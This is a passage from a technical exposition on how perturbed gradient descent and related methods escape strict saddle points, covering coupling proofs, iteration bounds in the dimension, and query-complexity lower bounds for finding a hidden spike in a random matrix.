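Inserting these formulas gives √(2ηTF) = √(ε/ρ)/(5ι), which is four fifths of S. The kick adds at most R, which is less than a hundredth of S. So a stuck run stays within S of x̃ for all T steps.

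The constants are better suited to a short proof than to practice. In single-precision arithmetic, a kick of length 10⁻¹² would be lost to rounding when added to parameters of ordinary size. The required fall F is also much smaller than a typical escape would produce. If the unstable component reached S on a quadratic loss with γ = √(ρε), the loss would fall by ½γS², which is about 1.6ι times F, or 71 times F in the example. The gap comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which is nearly tight when a run moves at constant speed, but an escaping run covers most of its distance in the last few growth times.

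### Two copies of one run

Suppose two starting points x₀ and x₀′ in the ball of kicks differ only along the unstable direction, so that x₀′ = x₀ + s·e, where e is the unit eigenvector with eigenvalue −γ and s is the separation. If both runs get stuck, they both stay within S of x̃, and the proof shows that this is impossible unless s is tiny.

Let h_t = x_t′ − x_t be the difference between the copies after t steps, and let H be the Hessian at x̃. The difference between the two gradients equals (H + E_t)h_t, where H + E_t is the average Hessian on the line segment between the copies. Subtracting one update from the other gives

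h_{t+1} = (I − ηH)h_t − ηE_t h_t.

The gradient at x̃ cancels from this equation because it moves both copies by the same amount. The strong push in the example above also cancels, because both copies start with the same y and therefore have the same −½a‖y‖². The remaining terms are proportional to h_t. As long as both copies stay within S of x̃, the second smoothness inequality implies that ‖E_t‖ is at most ρS.

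Unrolling the equation splits the difference into two parts, h_t = p_t + q_t, with

p_t = (1 + ηγ)ᵗ s·e

q_t = −η[(I − ηH)ᵗ⁻¹E₀h₀ + (I − ηH)ᵗ⁻²E₁h₁ + … + E_{t−1}h_{t−1}].

The first part is what an exactly quadratic loss would give. The second is the error that the changing Hessian causes. This error has the same form as the sum over past noise in the previous section, with each step adding a small disturbance that later steps amplify.

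The claim is that ‖q_t‖ never exceeds half of ‖p_t‖ during the T steps. At t = 0 the error is zero. Suppose the claim holds up to step t. Then ‖h_k‖ is at most 2‖p_k‖ for every k up to t (in fact at most 1.5‖p_k‖, but the cruder number is enough). No eigenvalue of I − ηH exceeds 1 + ηγ in size, because −γ is the most negative eigenvalue of H and η is 1/ℓ. So the disturbance from step k contributes at most

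η · (1 + ηγ)^(t−k) · ρS · 2(1 + ηγ)ᵏ s = 2ηρS(1 + ηγ)ᵗ s

to q_{t+1}. The exponents add up to t, so this bound is the same for every k. An early disturbance is small and has long to grow, and a late one is large and has little time. There are at most T disturbances, so

‖q_{t+1}‖ ≤ 2ηρST · ‖p_{t+1}‖.

With the values in the table,

2ηρST = 2 · (1/ℓ) · ρ · √(ε/ρ)/(4ι) · ιℓ/√(ρε) = ½.

The factors ℓ and ι cancel, and √(ε/ρ)/√(ρε) = 1/ρ, which cancels ρ. The claim therefore holds at step t + 1, and by induction for all T steps.

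The calculation explains why S has to be so small. Negative curvature is guaranteed within a distance γ/ρ of x̃. For the weakest curvature that the proof covers, this distance is √(ε/ρ), and S is only 1/(4ι) of it. The errors accumulate over about ι growth times, so the error allowed in each is proportional to 1/ι.

The induction also relies on the copies differing along the steepest unstable direction. If they differed along a weaker one, disturbances along the steepest direction could outgrow the separation, and the induction would fail.

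After T steps the copies are thus at least ½(1 + ηγ)ᵀs apart. But two points within S of x̃ are at most 2S apart. Both runs can be stuck only if

s ≤ w, where w = 4S(1 + ηγ)⁻ᵀ.

If the starting points are more than w apart, at least one of the two runs escapes. The argument does not show which one, but the next step works for either.

On an exactly quadratic loss, the slab described in the previous section has thickness 2S(1 + ηγ)⁻ᵀ. The bound w is twice that, so within the radius S the changing Hessian at most doubles the thickness. Running for another ln 2 ≈ 0.7 growth times offsets this increase.

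### From a thin region to a small probability

On any straight line through the ball of kicks parallel to e, any two points in the stuck region are at most w apart, so the stuck part of the line fits into an interval of length w. The stuck region may bend or tilt from one line to the next, but it is never thicker than w along e.

Adding up over all the lines, the volume of the stuck region is at most w times the volume of the ball's (d − 1)-dimensional cross-section. Dividing by the volume of the whole ball gives the chance of a stuck kick:

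share of stuck kicks ≤ (w/R)√(d/π).

Jin and colleagues get the factor √(d/π) by rounding up the ratio of the two volumes. At a million parameters, the exact factor is 399 and the rounded one is 564.

T steps are at least ι growth times, since γ is at least √(ρε). In one growth time the separation grows by (1 + ηγ)^(1/ηγ), which is at least 2 whenever ηγ is at most 1. So w is at most 4S·2^(−ι), and with S and R from the table

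share of stuck kicks ≤ (400ι²ℓ/√(ρε)) · √(d/π) · 2^(−ι).

Each additional growth time halves the permitted width and therefore the chance of failure, apart from the slowly growing ι². Cancelling √d takes ½ log₂ d halvings, which is about 3.3 at d = 100 and 10 at d = 1,000,000. Going from a hundred parameters to a million therefore adds only about 6.6 growth times. For small ηγ, the separation actually grows by a factor of about 2.7 per growth time, so the increase is about 4.6 growth times, the same as on a quadratic loss.

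The same formula gives the number of steps for a whole escape. With ℓ = ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001 again, the weakest curvature covered is 0.01. Jin and colleagues round 400/√π up to 256. With that constant, a failure probability of at most 0.001 requires ι to be 38.5 at d = 100 and 45.6 at d = 1,000,000, or about 3,850 and 4,560 steps. The difference is 7.1 growth times instead of 6.6 because ι² also grows.

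Most of the slack in these numbers comes from sources other than the changing Hessian. If we keep S and R at their values for a million parameters but use the true growth of 1% per step instead of a doubling per 100 steps, the volume bound reaches 0.001 after about 3,160 steps, compared with about 3,060 on an exactly quadratic loss with the same S and R.

The kick can raise the loss, since it may point uphill, but by at most εR + ½ℓR², which is less than F/2. An escape therefore leaves the loss at least F/2 below its value at x̃. We can use this decrease to bound how many saddles a whole training run can meet.

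### The longer proof of 2017

In their original proof, Jin and colleagues also compare two copies of a run, but they fix the separation first. They take two kicks about δR/√d apart, where δ is the permitted failure probability, and show that at least one leads to escape within on the order of (1/ηγ) ln(dℓ/(γδ)) steps.

Much of that proof dealt with localization. Without the improve-or-localize inequality, the proof divided the eigenvectors of the Hessian into two groups. Moving along directions of clearly negative curvature lowers the quadratic approximation of the loss, so a run whose loss has not fallen enough cannot have moved far along them. Along the other directions, a disturbance can at most triple in the time allowed, and the proof used induction to bound both the distance moved and the rise in loss this movement could cause.

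They also split the difference between the copies into a piece along e and a piece across it. They showed that the piece across e never overtakes the piece along e, which grows by a factor of at least 1 + ½ηγ per step. This guarantees only half the growth rate of a quadratic loss, but the escape time still grows only logarithmically with dimension. Their proof needs a step size of at most c/ℓ, where c is a small, unspecified constant, whereas the 2019 proof works with η = 1/ℓ. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the simplification to the improve-or-localize inequality.

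*Exit Time Analysis for Approximations of Gradient Descent Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2020) instead uses matrix perturbation theory to approximate individual trajectories more closely. This requires a real analytic loss. The bound also depends on the smallest gap between Hessian eigenvalues, whereas the coupling argument needs no such gap.

### How much smoothness the proof needs

The constant ρ enters the argument only through the bound ‖E_t‖ ≤ ρS, which compares the Hessian at x̃ with the Hessian at points within distance S of x̃. The argument does not need this bound farther away.

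Criscitiello and Boumal (2019), in *Efficiently escaping saddle points on manifolds*, state the assumption in this weaker form, and only for the points the algorithm visits. They use it to extend the result to curved spaces such as spheres, which arise when the parameters must satisfy constraints. At a point with a small gradient, their algorithm makes the kick and takes the next T steps in the flat tangent space, then returns to the curved space. The proof of Jin and colleagues applies almost unchanged in the tangent space.

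A single ρ does not have to hold everywhere either. No single ρ does for the matrix loss from the first section, so Jin and colleagues confined their analysis of it to a bounded region. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity*, assume only that the value of the loss at a point limits the size of the Hessian there and its rate of change nearby. Gradient descent with a small enough step lowers the loss, and so, with high probability, does each kick followed by T steps. The starting loss therefore fixes values of ℓ and ρ that remain valid for the whole run. Under this assumption, they prove a bound with the same dependence on d and ε as the original one. It covers the matrix loss and phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a signal from measurements without their signs. However, a higher starting loss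 can force a smaller step size, and their simulations showed the same effect.

The induction doesn't need the change in the Hessian to be proportional to distance. If the Hessian changes by at most m(S) within a distance S of x̃, the condition becomes 2η·m(S)·T ≤ ½. Some positive S satisfies this whenever m(S) tends to zero with S. For example, if the Hessian changes like the square root of the distance, S and the guaranteed fall in the loss are smaller, but the separation still grows exponentially.

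The argument breaks when the Hessian does not settle down to a fixed matrix near the saddle. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019), in *Proximal methods avoid active strict saddles of weakly convex functions*, give an example in two dimensions:

f(x, y) = (|x| + |y|)² − 2x² = y² − x² + 2|x||y|.

Along the x-axis the function is −x², so the origin has a direction of negative curvature. But the term 2|x||y| pushes the iterate back towards the y-axis. For positive x and y, gradient flow obeys x′ = 2x − 2y and y′ = −2x − 2y. Solving these equations shows that every run that starts with |y| > (1 + √2)|x| reaches the y-axis and then slides along it into the origin. These starting points make up a quarter of all directions. On a line parallel to the x-axis at height y, the starting points that get stuck fill an interval of length 0.83|y|, and running longer does not shorten it.

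This function has creases along both axes, where its gradient jumps. Davis and Drusvyatskiy smooth away the jumps by replacing f with its Moreau envelope, whose value at z is the minimum over all z′ of f(z′) plus a penalty proportional to ‖z′ − z‖². The envelope has a continuous gradient and curves downward along the x-axis, but they show that gradient descent on it still converges to the origin from a cone of starting points.

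A continuous gradient is therefore not enough. Doubling the distance from the origin multiplies both f and its envelope by four, so the second derivatives are constant along each ray from the origin but differ between rays. Zooming in never makes the surface look more like a single quadratic. In the proof, m(S) would stay constant as S shrinks, and no choice of radius would keep the error below half. Jin and colleagues accordingly call the assumption on the Hessian essential.

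However, Davis and Drusvyatskiy point out that adding a small linear tilt to the function generally removes this behaviour, because only those critical points of the tilted function that are local minima can attract a whole cone of starting points.

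## How long does a whole training run take?

A training run may pass many saddles on its way down, and every escape costs steps. But every escape also lowers the loss by a guaranteed amount, and the loss cannot fall below its minimum f*, so the number of escapes is limited. From this, Jin and colleagues derived in 2017 that perturbed gradient descent finds an ε-second-order stationary point in a number of steps of order

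ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)ι⁴/ε².

Here ι sets how many growth times one escape may take, and it grows in proportion to log d. The bound for one escape therefore contains a single factor of log d, while the bound for a whole run contains its fourth power. In this section, the escape time is the number of steps until the loss is at least F/2 below its value before the kick.

### The algorithm

The version with single kicks needs four settings: the accuracy ε, the step size η = 1/ℓ, the waiting time T and the radius R of the ball from which each kick is drawn.

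```
x ← x₀
repeat
    if ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and the last kick (if any) was at least T steps ago
        x ← x + ξ, with ξ uniformly random in the ball of radius R
    x ← x − η∇f(x)
```

Just after a kick the gradient is still tiny, so without the waiting time the algorithm would kick again at every step. The 2017 version also stops if, T steps after a kick, the loss has not fallen by a set amount. It then returns the point it was at just before the kick. The lack of progress is strong evidence that this point has no strongly negative curvature, because otherwise the loss would almost certainly have fallen by that amount.

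### Adding up the falls in the loss

The loss can fall by at most Δ = f(x₀) − f*. Suppose a run has taken some number of steps without yet visiting an ε-second-order stationary point.

At any step outside the T steps that follow a kick, the gradient norm exceeds ε, since otherwise the algorithm would have made a kick. By the argument behind the classical bound in the first section, there are fewer than 2ℓΔ/ε² such steps.

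All other steps belong to an escape. The kick started from a point with a gradient norm of at most ε. That point is not ε-second-order stationary, so it has an eigenvalue below −√(ρε), and the result of the previous section applies: with high probability, the loss is at least F/2 lower T steps later. There can be at most 2Δ/F such escapes, and together they take at most 2ΔT/F steps. With the values of T and F that Jin and colleagues chose in 2019,

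T/F = [ιℓ/√(ρε)] · [50ι³/√(ε³/ρ)] = 50ι⁴ℓ/ε².

The whole run therefore takes at most (100ι⁴ + 2)ℓΔ/ε² steps, plus at most T for an unfinished escape. The constant ρ cancels except inside ι. A larger ρ reduces the guaranteed fall, but it also raises the curvature threshold, which shortens the escape by the same factor.

Every kick has to succeed, so ι must be larger than for a single escape. With ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1, ε = 0.0001, a million parameters and a failure probability of 0.001 for the whole run, there can be up to about 8 × 10¹³ kicks, so each can have a failure probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁷. This raises ι from 45.6 to 93.9.

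| Dimension d | ι | Steps allowed per escape | Bound on the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.7 | 8,670 | 5.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000,000 | 93.9 | 9,390 | 7.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 104.7 | 10,470 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Multiplying d by ten billion lengthens one escape by about a fifth and roughly doubles the bound on the whole run. That bound is far too large to be a useful estimate of how long a run takes. With the same constants, the classical bound for reaching a small gradient is 2 × 10⁸ steps, about four billion times smaller. The gap comes from constants and powers of logarithms, which Jin and colleagues ignore when they write that perturbed gradient descent takes "almost the same" time.

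### Where the four powers come from

One power of ι comes from the escape time T, which is proportional to ι. The other three come from the fall F, which is proportional to 1/ι³. The improve-or-localize inequality gives F ≈ S²/(2ηT), where S is the localization radius from the previous section and is proportional to 1/ι. S² therefore contributes two of the three powers, and T contributes the third.

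So three of the four powers of ι come from the small decrease in loss that the proof guarantees for each escape. On a quadratic loss, the decrease is ½γS², which is proportional to 1/ι². A proof that guaranteed this much would give a bound with ι³.

The fourth power of log d also depends on the run meeting as many saddles as the loss gap allows. If the run makes only K kicks before it finds a second-order stationary point, it takes at most 2ℓΔ/ε² + KT steps. For a fixed K, this bound grows linearly with log d.

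Adding noise at every step makes the algorithm simpler but the proven bound worse. Jin and colleagues' proof for this version uses a step size of 1/(ι⁹ℓ). The escape time is then proportional to ι¹⁰ and the guaranteed fall is proportional to 1/ι⁵, so the bound contains a factor of ι¹⁵. The quadratic calculation gives no reason to think continual noise is this much slower, and the high power probably comes from the proof technique.

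### From d⁴ to log d

The first bound, by Ge and colleagues, grew at least as fast as d⁴. Jin and colleagues report that Levy reduced the power of d to three in 2016 with normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so steps do not become tiny near a saddle. Jin and colleagues' own bound replaced the power of d with (log d)⁴.

The next improvement came from accelerated methods, which use momentum by adding part of the previous movement to each step. Near a saddle, this raises the relative growth per step from ηγ to the order of √(ηγ), so with ηγ = 0.01 a growth time shrinks from about 100 steps to about 10. Later in 2017, an accelerated method by Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan improved the dependence on accuracy from 1/ε² to 1/ε^1.75. However, its guaranteed fall per escape is even smaller, of order 1/(log d)⁵, and its bound contains (log d)⁶.

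*Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (Zhang and Li, 2021) kept the better dependence on ε and reduced the power of log d from six to one. The last column below gives the factor that depends on d, using natural logarithms and omitting constants.

| Method | Bound on the number of steps | Factor at d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy gradient descent (Ge and colleagues, 2015) | d⁴ or more, times a power of 1/ε | 10²⁴ |
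| Normalised gradient descent (Levy, 2016) | d³, times a power of 1/ε | 10¹⁸ |
| Perturbed gradient descent (Jin and colleagues, 2017) | (log d)⁴/ε² | 36,000 |
| Perturbed accelerated descent (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2017) | (log d)⁶/ε^1.75 | 7,000,000 |
| Descent with negative-curvature finding (Zhang and Li, 2021) | log d/ε^1.75 | 14 |

The accelerated method's extra logarithmic factors can outweigh its better dependence on ε. If we take the formulas at face value, at a million parameters the 2017 bound for the accelerated method is smaller than the bound for the plain method only when ε is below about 10⁻⁹.

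Two groups reached log d/ε^1.75 in 2016 with algorithms that multiply the Hessian by a vector, and later work replaced those products with differences of gradients. These methods run one loop inside another and have more settings to tune than Zhang and Li's later method, which reaches the same bound with a single loop.

The dependence on ε can improve only a little, at least for deterministic methods that use only gradients. Jin and colleagues cite a lower bound for these methods of order 1/ε^(12/7), or about 1/ε^1.71. The bound does not cover randomised methods, which include all the perturbed ones.

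### Finding the unstable direction without leaving the saddle

Perturbed gradient descent finds the unstable direction by letting the displacement grow, and the same motion along that direction lowers the loss. The proof has to keep this motion within the small radius S, so it can guarantee only a small decrease in the loss. Zhang and Li separate finding the direction from lowering the loss.

Their method keeps a vector y, which starts as a random vector of length r. At a point x̃ with a small gradient, it repeats the update

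y ← y − (‖y‖/(ℓr)) · [∇f(x̃ + r·y/‖y‖) − ∇f(x̃)].

The vector y supplies only a direction. The method evaluates the gradient at distance r from x̃ in that direction and subtracts the gradient at x̃ itself. The difference is approximately r times the Hessian H applied to the unit vector y/‖y‖. The factor in front then restores the length of y, so to a good approximation

y ← (I − H/ℓ)y.

This is the power method again, and on a quadratic loss y follows exactly the path that gradient descent's displacement from the saddle would follow. But y can grow without limit while the gradient evaluations stay at distance r, so the relative error from the changing Hessian is at most ρr/ℓ at every step. In practice, one can rescale y to length r after each step, which avoids huge numbers without affecting the search.

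With probability at least 1 − δ₀, the curvature along y is at most −√(ρε)/4 after

(8ℓ/√(ρε)) · ln[(ℓ/δ₀)√(d/(πρε))] steps.

The algorithm then makes one long move of length ¼√(ε/ρ), which is ι times the radius S, from x̃ along y or −y, whichever direction does not slope upward. The curvature may change considerably over this distance, but Zhang and Li show that the loss still falls by at least √(ε³/ρ)/384. This amount does not contain ι, so the only logarithm left is the one in the length of the search.

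Multiplying the largest possible number of escapes by the steps for each gives

3072 · (ℓΔ/ε²) · ln[(ℓ/δ₀)√(d/(πρε))].

For the million-parameter example, this is about 1.2 × 10¹³ steps, compared with 7.8 × 10¹⁷ for perturbed gradient descent. Using momentum in both the descent and the search then reduces the 1/ε² factor to 1/ε^1.75.

The theorem needs an extremely small r, though, about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ in the example, which even double-precision arithmetic would lose to rounding. In most of their experiments, Zhang and Li used r = 0.1, far larger than their theorem allows.

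### Dimension hidden in the constants

All these bounds also depend on ℓ and Δ, and on ρ at least inside the logarithm. They are almost dimension-free only if these quantities do not grow with d, but on many losses they do.

*Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2025) uses a simple test function, the sum of x_i⁴ − x_i² over all d coordinates. Moving one coordinate from zero to a minimum lowers the loss by ¼, so a run that starts at the origin has Δ = d/4. The bound on the run's length then grows slightly faster than d.

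The true number of steps grows much more slowly with d than the linear bound suggests. The coordinates do not interact, and each moves away from zero exponentially. After a random kick of length R, the slowest coordinate typically starts at a distance of order R/d^(3/2) from zero, so waiting for it adds only about 1.5 ln d growth times. The bound has a linear factor only because it counts escapes through the total loss.

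A gradient with d equal components has a norm √d times as large as each component, so one could let ε grow in proportion to √d instead of fixing it. The ratio Δ/ε² would then stay constant and the linear factor would disappear, but the curvature threshold √(ρε) would grow like d^(1/4). With an accuracy of 0.0001 per coordinate and ρ = 24, which is valid where no coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value, the threshold passes 2 at about 2.8 million parameters. The curvature at the origin is −2, so beyond that size the origin counts as second-order stationary under the definition.

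Matrix factorisation shows the same effect in a problem of practical interest. Jin and colleagues extend the example from the first section to a matrix of rank q, which the algorithm approximates by UUᵀ with a d × q matrix U. Starting from U = 0, the number of steps until U is within ε of a global minimum is of order

qκ⁴(log(dκ/δ))⁴ + κ log(σ/ε),

where δ is the failure probability, σ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the matrix and κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to σ. The rank enters through the initial loss gap. If it grows in proportion to d, so does the bound. The ratio κ matters even more, because doubling it multiplies the first term by at least 16. Jin and colleagues suspect that an analysis specific to this loss would reduce the fourth power.

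The second term is much smaller. Near a minimum, the loss has enough curvature for plain gradient descent to converge geometrically, so the number of steps needed to reach accuracy ε grows only as log(1/ε).

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends noisy gradient descent to new settings, where the dependence on dimension is often worse or harder to determine. Qin, Cantoni and Pu (2025), in *Convergence Analysis of Noisy Distributed Gradient Descent for Non-convex Optimization*, study a network of agents that each hold part of the loss and their own copy of the parameters. At every step, each agent averages its copy with those of its neighbours, then takes a noisy gradient step. Their stated bound is polynomial in the dimension, not polylogarithmic.

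Their analysis treats all m copies as one point in md dimensions and adds a penalty to the loss when the copies disagree. The smoothness constant ℓ of this combined loss contains a term proportional to 1/η, so ℓ grows as the step size η shrinks.

*On the Convergence of a Noisy Gradient Method* (Qin and Pu, 2025) considers agents that divide a fixed resource among themselves. The run length is of order 1/(ε²η²), which does not explicitly depend on d. However, the theorem holds only for step sizes below some limit, and its statement gives no formula for that limit. If the limit shrinks as d grows, the step size must eventually shrink too, and the run lengthens with the inverse square of the step size.

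In *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026) avoid randomness by adding a penalty on negative Hessian eigenvalues to the loss. The original gradient vanishes at a strict saddle, but the penalty's gradient generally does not, so the dynamics move past the saddle without noise. The guarantee is for continuous time, and the user can choose the convergence rate.

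Computing all the eigenvalues at each step takes on the order of d³ operations, or 10¹⁸ with a million parameters, whereas a step of perturbed gradient descent takes on the order of d. Mudrik and colleagues note that an iterative eigenvalue method can reduce d³ to d², which with a million parameters is still a million times more than perturbed gradient descent needs.

The method also requires the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian to change to first order as the iterate moves away from the saddle. On an exactly quadratic loss, the Hessian is constant, so the penalty gives no push. It also gives no push at the origin of the matrix loss from the first section, where the Hessian changes only to second order. None of these three papers improves on Zhang and Li's bound for ordinary gradient methods.

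### Steps measured against dimension

The available experiments give only weak evidence on whether the number of steps in real runs grows as log d or (log d)⁴. Zhang and Li tested a loss with one unstable direction at d = 10, 100 and 1,000, with 100 runs each. They gave perturbed gradient descent 30, 90 and 190 steps respectively, and their own method 30, 60 and 90. The two methods lowered the loss by similar amounts.

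They chose these step counts by hand, and their text and figure caption give different values for the negative curvature, 1 in one and 0.01 in the other. The loss also has only one saddle to escape, and for a single saddle the quadratic calculation predicts that each tenfold increase in d adds the same number of steps for both methods. Three hand-picked points are too few to overturn that prediction.

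Alpay and Alakkad's algorithm sets the length of an escape in advance, using a formula that contains log d. The logarithmic growth they report when they plot this length against d would therefore appear however the loss behaved. They also report that their method needs 5,420 steps to reach an approximate second-order stationary point of a random quadratic with 100 parameters. But a quadratic with a clearly negative eigenvalue has no such point, and one without negative eigenvalues has no strict saddle to escape.

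The two-neuron simulations by Li and colleagues are better evidence because they measured the escape time directly. They also involve only one saddle, so they support logarithmic growth for a single escape but don't show which power of the logarithm applies to a training run that passes many saddles.

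## Can the dependence on dimension be removed altogether?

Every bound so far for escaping strict saddles contains at least one factor of log d. No algorithm that learns about the loss only through gradients can remove it. Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht (2017) proved this in *On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* for one of the simplest strict-saddle problems, finding the top eigenvector of a symmetric matrix M. An algorithm that can only multiply M by vectors of its choice needs on the order of log d products. This holds even if the algorithm is randomised and chooses each vector based on earlier results, and even if the top eigenvalue is far larger than the rest.

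### Products as gradients

The lower bound is on the number of queries. In each query, the algorithm chooses a vector v and receives the exact product Mv. Its choice may depend on all earlier products and on random numbers, and it may do any amount of computation between queries. After T queries it outputs a unit vector x, and it succeeds if xᵀMx is close to the top eigenvalue, which is the largest value xᵀMx can take for a unit vector.

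The gradient of −½xᵀMx is −Mx, so each product with M is a gradient with its sign flipped. Minimising this function over the unit sphere is a strict-saddle problem whose stationary points are the unit eigenvectors of M. As with the matrix loss from the first section, if the top eigenvalue μ₁ is distinct, only the top eigenvectors ±u₁ are minima, and the others have negative curvature towards u₁. The bound also covers gradient methods for the matrix loss, because its gradient, ‖x‖²x − Mx, takes only one product to compute.

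### A spike hidden in noise

The hard instance is a random matrix

M = βuuᵀ + W.

Here u is a uniformly random unit vector, and W is a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d off the diagonal and 2/d on it. The term βuuᵀ is called the spike. In high dimension, the eigenvalues of W lie between about −2 and 2. With β = 10, the spike gives M a top eigenvalue of about 10.1, while the others stay between about −2 and 2. Since W contributes at most about 2 to xᵀMx, any unit vector x that brings xᵀMx within 10% of its maximum must have a squared overlap (u·x)² of at least 0.7 with u.

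The spike produces an eigenvalue that stands out from the rest, but it is hard to see in the individual entries of the matrix, because with a million parameters a typical entry of 10uuᵀ is about 10⁻⁵, compared with about 10⁻³ for W.

Shifting this matrix gives the loss ½xᵀ(3I − M)x, which has a saddle at the origin. One Hessian eigenvalue is about −7.1, and the others lie between about 1 and 5. To get below the saddle's loss, an algorithm must find a direction in which xᵀMx exceeds 3‖x‖², which requires a squared overlap with u of more than about 0.1. In this section, the escape time is the number of gradients until the loss is below its value at the saddle, so a lower bound on the number of gradients needed to find the spike is also a lower bound on the escape time.

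### How fast the overlap can grow

A query with a unit vector v returns

Mv = β(u·v)u + Wv.

The second term is a random vector of length about 1. A first guess has a squared overlap of about 1/d with u, so the answer's component along u has length only about β/√d. The power method uses this answer, rescaled, as its next query, which raises the squared overlap to about β²/d. With β = 10, the growth factor is about 100 at first and falls towards 25 in later steps.

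A cleverer algorithm could combine all the answers so far, and most of the proof goes into showing that this helps only by a constant factor per query. Let τ_k/d be a ceiling on the squared overlap of the k-th query. A vector chosen without any information exceeds an overlap of τ/d with a probability of roughly e^(−τ/2). If all earlier queries stayed below their ceilings, Simchowitz and colleagues show that the chance of query k breaking its own is at most roughly

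2 exp[½β²(τ₁ + … + τ_{k−1}) − ¼τ_k].

The first term in the exponent bounds what the earlier answers can reveal about u, and the second reflects how rare a large overlap is by luck. The chance becomes small once τ_k is well above 2β² times the sum of the earlier ceilings. For large β, the last of these dominates the sum, so the ceilings grow by a factor of about 2β² per query. Starting from 1/d, the squared overlap cannot reach a constant size until T is about

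ln d / ln(2β²).

With β = 10, the ceiling rises by a factor of about 200 per query, not far above what the power method achieves.

Adaptivity makes the proof difficult. If an algorithm happened to query a vector close to u, one answer would reveal u almost completely, so bounding what the best possible query could reveal is useless. A standard mutual-information argument allows the overlap to grow by a factor of order log d per query, which gives a lower bound of only log d/log log d queries. To get the full log d, Simchowitz and colleagues restrict the calculation to runs in which no overlap has yet exceeded its ceiling, because a few extremely lucky runs would otherwise dominate the average.

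### The theorem and the power method

Let α be the ratio of the second-largest eigenvalue to the largest, in absolute value. In the hard instance it is about 2/β. The theorem gives constants α₀, c₁ and c₂ such that, for α below α₀ and large enough d, any algorithm with T queries comes within a small constant fraction of the top eigenvalue with probability at most

c₁ exp[−c₂d(α/α₀)^(2T)].

Each query shrinks the exponent by a constant factor. If T is ln d/(4 ln(α₀/α)), the exponent is still c₂√d, which is 1,000c₂ for a million parameters. An algorithm with too few queries is therefore almost certain to fail, and rerunning it with new random numbers does not help.

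An algorithm needs on the order of log d/log(1/α) queries to succeed with constant probability. The power method succeeds with the same order of queries, so the bound is tight when the gap is large. The Lanczos algorithm makes essentially the same queries as the power method but outputs the best vector in the span of those queries.

The probability in the theorem is an average over random matrices, so the logarithm is not limited to a few contrived matrices. First-order methods can solve convex problems in a number of iterations that does not depend on d, so strict-saddle problems are harder in this respect, though only by a logarithm.

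Holding the noise per coordinate fixed removed the logarithm from the time to reach a fixed length S, but it does not avoid the bound. About 1/d of the kick's squared length still lies along the unstable direction. In the saddle above, the loss falls below the saddle's value only when the unstable component outweighs the other d − 1 combined, which again takes a number of steps proportional to log d.

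### Telling a saddle from a minimum

Deciding whether a downhill direction exists might seem easier than finding one, since the answer is only yes or no. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this also takes on the order of log d queries. Their test has to decide whether M is W alone, with a top eigenvalue of about 2, or W plus a spike of strength β. For large β and d, the two error probabilities of any T-query test add up to at least

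1 − (β/β₀)ᵀ/dᶜ,

where β₀ and c are positive constants. Tossing a coin gives a sum of 1, so a test is hardly better than guessing until T is of order log d/log β.

In the saddle version, the origin is a strict saddle if the spike is present and a minimum if it is absent. An algorithm that has reached a minimum therefore needs about log d more gradients to rule out a strict saddle.

### Small gaps

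The 2017 argument allows the overlap to grow by a constant factor per query however close the top two eigenvalues are. This is too generous when they are close. Writing g for the relative gap (μ₁ − μ₂)/μ₁, the power method takes about (log d)/g queries. Simchowitz, El Alaoui and Recht (2018), in *Tight Query Complexity Lower Bounds for PCA*, proved that every method needs at least on the order of

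(log d)/√g

queries, provided d is at least a certain polynomial in 1/g. Finding the top r eigenvectors multiplies this by r, and a block version of the Lanczos algorithm matches the bound.

The hard instance is again a spike in noise, but the spike's strength β is now just above 1, the threshold at which it separates from the noise. A gap of 0.01 corresponds to β ≈ 1.15. When β is this close to 1, each query can increase the squared overlap by a factor of at most 1 + O(√g).

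A suitable shift also turns these matrices into saddles, with ηγ proportional to g when η = 1/ℓ. The 2018 bound therefore shows that no gradient method can escape these saddles more than a constant factor faster than momentum does.

At very high precision, the number of queries is no longer logarithmic in d. According to *The gradient complexity of linear regression* (2019), approximating the top eigenvector to a precision of order 1/s² takes on the order of s queries, up to logarithmic factors. When s is close to d, this is nearly as many as are needed to read the entire matrix.

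### Why randomness and feedback are both necessary

A deterministic method needs on the order of d queries in the worst case. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the loss −x₁² in a rotated coordinate system. An adversary who knows the method can choose the rotation so that the method's queries miss the one downhill direction until they span nearly the whole space.

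Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension*, prove a version that also covers algorithms with access to function values and Hessian-vector products. Each query consists of a point x and a direction w, and the adversary answers as if the loss were ½‖x‖², with gradient x and Hessian-vector product w. After K queries, the points and directions span at most 2K dimensions. If d = 2K + 1, some unit vector q is perpendicular to them all. All the answers are then consistent with the loss

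½‖x − (q·x)q‖² + cos(q·x) − 1,

which has a strict saddle at the origin and falls to −2 at distance π along q. The algorithm has therefore not found any point below the saddle after (d − 1)/2 queries, which is about 500,000 at a million parameters. Dragomir and colleagues' own method adds a small random vector at the start of each iteration's inner computation, and it escapes this saddle with high probability in a number of queries polylogarithmic in d.

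Random queries do not help much if the algorithm must choose them all in advance. k random directions capture only about k/d of the squared length of u, so the overlap grows linearly with the number of queries instead of exponentially. *Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra* (2014) gives a proof by Oded Regev that estimating the top singular value of a d × d matrix takes on the order of d² linear measurements if they are all fixed in advance. Each product Mv gives d measurements, so a non-adaptive method needs on the order of d products.

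### The price of the full Hessian

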